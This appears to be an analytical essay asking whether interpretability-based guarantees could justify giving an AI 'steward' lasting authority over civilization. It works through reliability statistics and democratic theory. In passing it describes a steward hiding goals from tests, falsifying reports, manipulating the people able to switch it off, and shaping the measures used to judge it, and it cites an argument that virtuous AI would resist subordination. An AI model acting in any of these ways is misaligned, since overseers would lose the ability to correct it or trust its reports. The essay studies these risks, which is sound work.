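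But the exception is sometimes the person who is thinking clearly. *Eliciting latent knowledge* imagines a system that considers many possible mixtures of air for people to breathe, most of which would slowly drive them mad. People breathing ordinary air would be the exception, so the comparison would favor the people who had gone mad. ARC suggests having the system watch for such changes, even if it doesn't understand how they cause harm, but has no finished method.

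In *A Mike's-Eye View*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Mike Winer suspects that if ARC's tools work at all, they could be used to train a system toward either corrigibility or indirect normativity. He says that ARC hasn't worked out how to do either and won't be able to test such techniques for years.

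## What a guarantee about a steward of civilization would require

Suppose ARC succeeds, and we can calculate how an AI system will behave from an explanation of its weights. Before making that system a steward, and letting it run much of a civilization's affairs, we would still need an argument that leads from the explanation to trust. The argument has six premises:

1. The steward's good behavior has an explanation.
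2. Somebody can find the explanation.
3. The explanation yields accurate estimates of what the steward will do.
4. The property we estimate is goodwill, or a fair stand-in for it.
5. The input distribution covers the decisions the steward will actually make.
6. The estimated risk is low enough to accept.

The argument fails if any premise is false. Christiano thinks the first is very likely true and gives the second less than even odds. Researchers have confirmed the third only for certain random networks and a few tiny trained ones. The fourth becomes harder to satisfy as the question shifts from something a program can answer to whether a decision was good. The last two would remain in doubt even if ARC solved every problem it is working on now.

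### Fifteen trillion clean trials

Suppose the steward makes a billion decisions a year for fifty years, and we accept at most a 1% chance that any of them causes an irreversible failure, such as a nuclear war or a permanent loss of people's control. That makes 5 × 10^10 decisions, so the chance of such a failure per decision can be at most

0.01 / (5 × 10^10) = 2 × 10^−13

By the rule of three, showing this by sampling takes 3 / (2 × 10^−13), or about 15 trillion, clean trials. At its normal pace, the steward would need 15,000 years to make that many decisions. With a 1% limit, the clean trials have to outnumber the decisions by 300 to 1, even for a steward that makes fewer decisions.

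A data center running a million trials a second would finish in six months. But somebody would also have to judge whether each decision did irreversible harm, and that harm might take years to appear.

Engineers faced this problem long ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a 10^−9 chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for over a million years, on average, before failing. Testers could instead fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement, but for one real program, finding the last bug they needed to fix to reach the required reliability would take about 340,000 years.

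Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems that can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, sixteen days of testing are enough. A steward that made only a few major decisions a year would be slow in this sense, but Butler and Finelli caution that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

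ARC wants to replace the trials with a calculation, but the calculation could underestimate the risk. Wu and Hilton's best methods for estimating the probabilities of rare tokens were typically off by a factor of about five, and with an error that large, a risk calculated as 1% could really be 5%. If the estimate were a thousand times too low, we should expect ten irreversible failures in the fifty years.

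Whether 1% is acceptable depends on the alternative. Suppose the risk of an irreversible catastrophe under human government is 0.1% a year, or about 5% over fifty years. The steward would then be safer, provided it removed the existing risks and didn't just add its own. Someone who expects an uncontrolled AI system to take over otherwise might also accept a riskier steward than someone who thinks people can wait. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of keeping AI systems under control will break down before AI broadly surpasses people.

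### Failures that come together

The figure of 2 × 10^−13 doesn't assume that failures are independent, because the chance of at least one failure in N decisions is always at most N times the average failure rate per decision. When failures cluster, that chance is lower, although each cluster does more damage.

The number of clean trials we need as evidence depends on which trials are independent. Suppose the steward misunderstands banking panics in a way that makes its decisions in any one panic all succeed or all fail together. We would learn nothing about panics from a trillion tests set in quiet times, and a trillion tests set in one simulated panic would amount to a single trial.

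| Failures are independent between | Allowed chance of failure per trial | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 2 × 10^−13 | 15 trillion |
| Years | 0.02% | 15,000 |
| Fifty-year terms | 1% | 300 |

Each row adds up to 15,000 years of service, but the evidence for the lower rows is much harder to collect. If a year's decisions succeed or fail together, 15 trillion decisions taken from ten simulated years count as ten trials, which rule out only failure rates above 26% a year. For the last row, testers would need 300 separate civilizations.

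Testing helps less against a hidden goal, because the steward would have the same goal in every simulated term. Suppose we think there is a 5% chance that the steward is waiting for an opportunity that no test will offer. Our total risk is then about 6%, and a thousand times as many clean trials would reduce it only to about 5%. To lower it further, we would need to know why the steward behaves well.

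Engineers often try to reduce failures by letting several systems vote. If three programs each fail once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, two or more fail on the same run about three times in a trillion. At one run per second, Butler and Finelli put the chance of such a joint failure within an hour at about 10^−8. If we don't know how the failures are related, that chance could be anywhere from zero to about 10^−2.

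Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing can easily miss such a correlation, as it could with the three rare conditions considered earlier. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, a century of testing would probably produce no joint failure, even though joint failures are hundreds of times as common as they would be under independence.

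Separate teams wrote those programs. AI systems that learned from much the same text could share more flaws, and copies of one system share all of them. AI systems can also act together. A commenter under *Returning to ARC* asked whether ARC's approach extends to many agents interacting over long periods, as OpenAI's agents seem to have done when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

### Decisions without precedent

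For a steward, no fixed input distribution is right, because today's decisions shape tomorrow's inputs:

next situation = W(situation, M(situation))

Here M is the steward and W is the world's response. Retraining M to lower its estimated risk also changes the situations it will face, so the old estimate no longer covers them.

A steward's decisions can change the conditions it works in, so its risk of failure can be much higher than the risk estimated from tests on today's decisions. Suppose the steward makes a billion decisions a year and, in today's conditions, fails once in 10 trillion decisions. Tests on today's decisions would then support an estimate of 0.5% for the risk of failure over fifty years. But suppose each decision also has a one in 10 billion chance of moving society into lasting new conditions, perhaps by making everyone dependent on one payment system, and that the steward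 fails once in 10 billion decisions in those conditions. The change would take ten years on average and the failure another ten, so the chance of a failure within fifty years would be about 96%.

Historical records could supply some of the missing distribution, but they show how people responded to human officials, and nobody has lived under a steward. Researchers could simulate people's responses, but the guarantee would then apply only to the simulation. The Alignment Research Center expects that estimating a distribution from real data will require a prior, a starting assumption about which distributions are plausible. For a steward, that would have to be an assumption about which futures are plausible.

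ARC would have to learn its description of the world from examples, as with a chatbot's inputs. The guarantee would be that if this description is right, the steward's risk is at most 1%. An explanation of the steward could support that estimate, but our evidence for the description would be that it has worked so far, and ARC refuses to accept that kind of evidence about a model.

We could also broaden the distribution. Suppose testers imagine a thousand very different futures and give each the same weight. If one of these futures comes true, the shift bound from the first section allows a failure rate up to a thousand times the average, so the average has to be below 2 × 10^−16, and even then the bound doesn't cover futures that nobody imagined.

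Shorter terms seem more promising. If people renew the steward's authority every year, the distribution has to cover only the coming year instead of the next fifty, and they can base each new estimate on the world as it is then. The allowed risk per decision is still 2 × 10^−13, because a 1% limit over fifty years leaves 0.02% for each year.

Renewal would also help if the steward changed. Another commenter under *Returning to ARC* asked whether the approach works for AI systems that keep learning while in use. An explanation of this year's weights might not apply to next year's. Butler and Finelli also note that establishing a failure rate takes even more testing if the rate changes over time.

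### Restraint and goodwill

A steward with goodwill acts for people's benefit, including where no rule applies. Goodwill is so hard to define that we might settle for restraint. A restrained steward never falsifies reports or blocks people from correcting or removing it. Investigators could often discover violations of either rule, so we can come closer to defining restraint precisely.

A steward could have goodwill without restraint. For example, it might hide a bank's weakness to prevent a panic. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) gives a more general reason that goodwill may not bring restraint. A steward that is certain of its goal has something to lose if people can interrupt it. If the goal is human welfare, it has no reason to destroy people, but it may have a reason to manage the few who can switch it off.

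Suppose 8,000 of the world's eight billion people can interrupt the steward, and the steward's goal is to maximize the sum of everyone's welfare. Manipulating those 8,000 would reduce the total by at most about a millionth, even if it ruined their lives. Manipulating them would therefore serve the steward's goal if removing the risk of interruption raised total welfare by two millionths.

This calculation assumes that the harm stays with the 8,000 and that the steward sees no value in people correcting its mistakes. Clark notes that a steward unsure of its own goal could prefer to defer to people, and that nobody has settled how often real systems would be certain of their goals. But evidence that a steward cares about welfare doesn't show that it will restrain itself, unless we can show that this concern includes doubt about its own judgment.

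### A steward that breaks no rules

A steward with perfect restraint would report truthfully, accept every correction and never exceed its powers. Each year it might find that machines can do more kinds of work better than people, and assign that work to machines.

In the United States, labor has received about 60% of national income for over a century. Suppose that share falls by 5% of its value each year while the economy grows by 8%. Total pay still rises by 2.6% a year and more than triples in fifty years, but by then labor's share is below 5%, and people have lost most of their power to bargain, strike or decide what the economy produces.

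Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, call this relative disempowerment. They argue that economies and governments have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people's work. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have little reason to give its citizens a say in government. Later, competition from machines for land and energy could leave people unable to afford basic needs. Nobody has to seize power for this to happen, and the paper concludes that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent it.

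This argument is a forecast. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes competition among many companies and states, which a single steward might be able to restrain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes two such scenarios and notes that accounts of this type assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

An assurance of restraint would be correct for this steward but would give no warning of the decline. A detector that looks for a catastrophe in each decision would also give no warning, because the decline is spread across fifty billion decisions and no single one causes it. A third commenter under *Returning to ARC* observed that ARC's agenda seems to assume we can tell whether short-run behavior leads to catastrophe in the long run. If the steward is restrained, people have to make that judgment. They would have accurate figures and the power to object, but incomes would be rising, and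 they might not ask about anything else.

A guarantee of the steward's goodwill would reveal the decline only if we had measured the right outcome. The steward does very well on income but badly on people's power over their own affairs.

We could ask for a little more than restraint without defining goodwill. For example, we could estimate how often the steward would warn people, unasked, when its projections show them losing influence. Warnings are observable, so this is easier to estimate than whether the steward cares. The estimate would still cover only the kinds of decline that somebody had thought to list.

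### Who keeps the final say

Some people would accept verified restraint as long as they could take back the steward's authority. Voters rarely have proof of an official's motives and rely on being able to remove the official. Fiduciary theory, which treats a government as a trustee, also supports this position. As *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes the theory, the people need not have chosen the trustee, but the trustee must act in their interest and they must be able to revoke the arrangement.

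Revocable authority also makes a guarantee easier to support with evidence. Suppose the steward makes a serious mistake once in a billion decisions, or about once a year, and people can undo all but one mistake in 5,000. The risk of an irreversible mistake over fifty years is again 1%. We could support those two figures with three billion clean decisions and 15,000 successful corrections, instead of 15 trillion clean decisions. If the authority is permanent, the risk keeps accumulating, and at 1% every fifty years it reaches 18% in a thousand years.

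The simpler calculation assumes that mistakes and failed corrections are independent, but a steward that wanted to keep its power would cause both at once. People might also lose the ability to use their authority even if nobody took it from them.

Rost examines a limited steward, with a constitutional mandate, human override and regular reauthorization, and assumes that it is at least trying to do its job. Legislatures could keep giving it new tasks because it performs well. Each decision would be democratic, but together they would leave human institutions with less and less to do. The steward could also shape the measures people use to judge its record. Rost concludes that an override that exists only on paper is not enough.

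Others want positive evidence of good values, and Rost's analysis gives them an argument. Unless someone invents limits that no ability can overcome, a steward much more capable than its overseers will stay within limits only if it accepts them, so its restraint depends on its values. Evidence about its values would also be more useful in unprecedented situations, where the rules may not fit.

But goodwill is the property ARC is furthest from being able to estimate, and good values might make a steward less willing to accept correction. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) argues that, on a roughly Aristotelian view of virtue, highly intelligent agents flourish only if they can choose their own projects and resist arbitrary interference, so training them to be subordinate would conflict with their flourishing.

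The remaining position is that people should keep the final say however good the evidence about the steward. The best-known argument for self-rule over guardianship, or rule by the wise for everyone's benefit, comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl. In an essay drawn from his book on the control of nuclear weapons, he wrote that guardians would need moral knowledge, knowledge of how to achieve their ends, and virtue, meaning the ability and will to pursue the public good. We could test a steward's practical knowledge by its results, and an explanation of its weights might provide evidence of its virtue, but nobody has proposed a test of moral knowledge that people with different values would accept.

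Dahl (1998), in *On Democracy*, grants that people often do well to rely on experts. A patient may follow a doctor's advice, but that is no reason to give the doctor the power to decide on the treatment. Governing also requires trade-offs that science cannot settle, such as whether to preserve a wilderness if miners would lose their jobs. Even if the guardians who govern are worthy at first, Dahl expects power to corrupt them within a few years or generations. He asks who would choose their successors and how people would remove the abusive ones.

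Some of these points depend on human nature. Dahl's evidence of corruption comes from human history, and an AI system need not share people's ambition or greed, although Clark's argument suggests that it could have its own reasons to hold on to power. Dahl also rejects guardianship only unless its advocates can solve these problems, which leaves the question slightly open. Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, disputes several of Dahl's arguments on the grounds that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others.

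*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) argues that an AI system's ability to detect more errors than people can doesn't give it the right to decide which errors matter. Similarly, a guarantee that a steward of civilization almost never fails would not show that it has that right.

The philosopher Philip Pettit has a stricter account of freedom, in which people are unfree if someone has the uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it. *Digital Domination* (2025) gives the example of a slave whose master leaves him alone, but who still adjusts his behavior to what the master might want. By this standard, no evidence of a steward's goodwill could make up for giving it final authority. Someone who cares only about how well people live will not be persuaded, and could reasonably prefer a steward with a 1% risk to a government with a 5% risk.

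The case for permanent authority is weak even on that person's terms, because premise 5 fails when nobody can specify an input distribution for an unlimited future. A limited and renewable role is easier to defend. People who rely on verified restraint could accept it, and so could Dahl, who thought that experts should be "on tap, not on top". But whether people could end such a role depends partly on whether enough of them still know how to run a power grid or a hospital. One way to find out would be to switch the steward off in a different service each month and see how well people manage without it.
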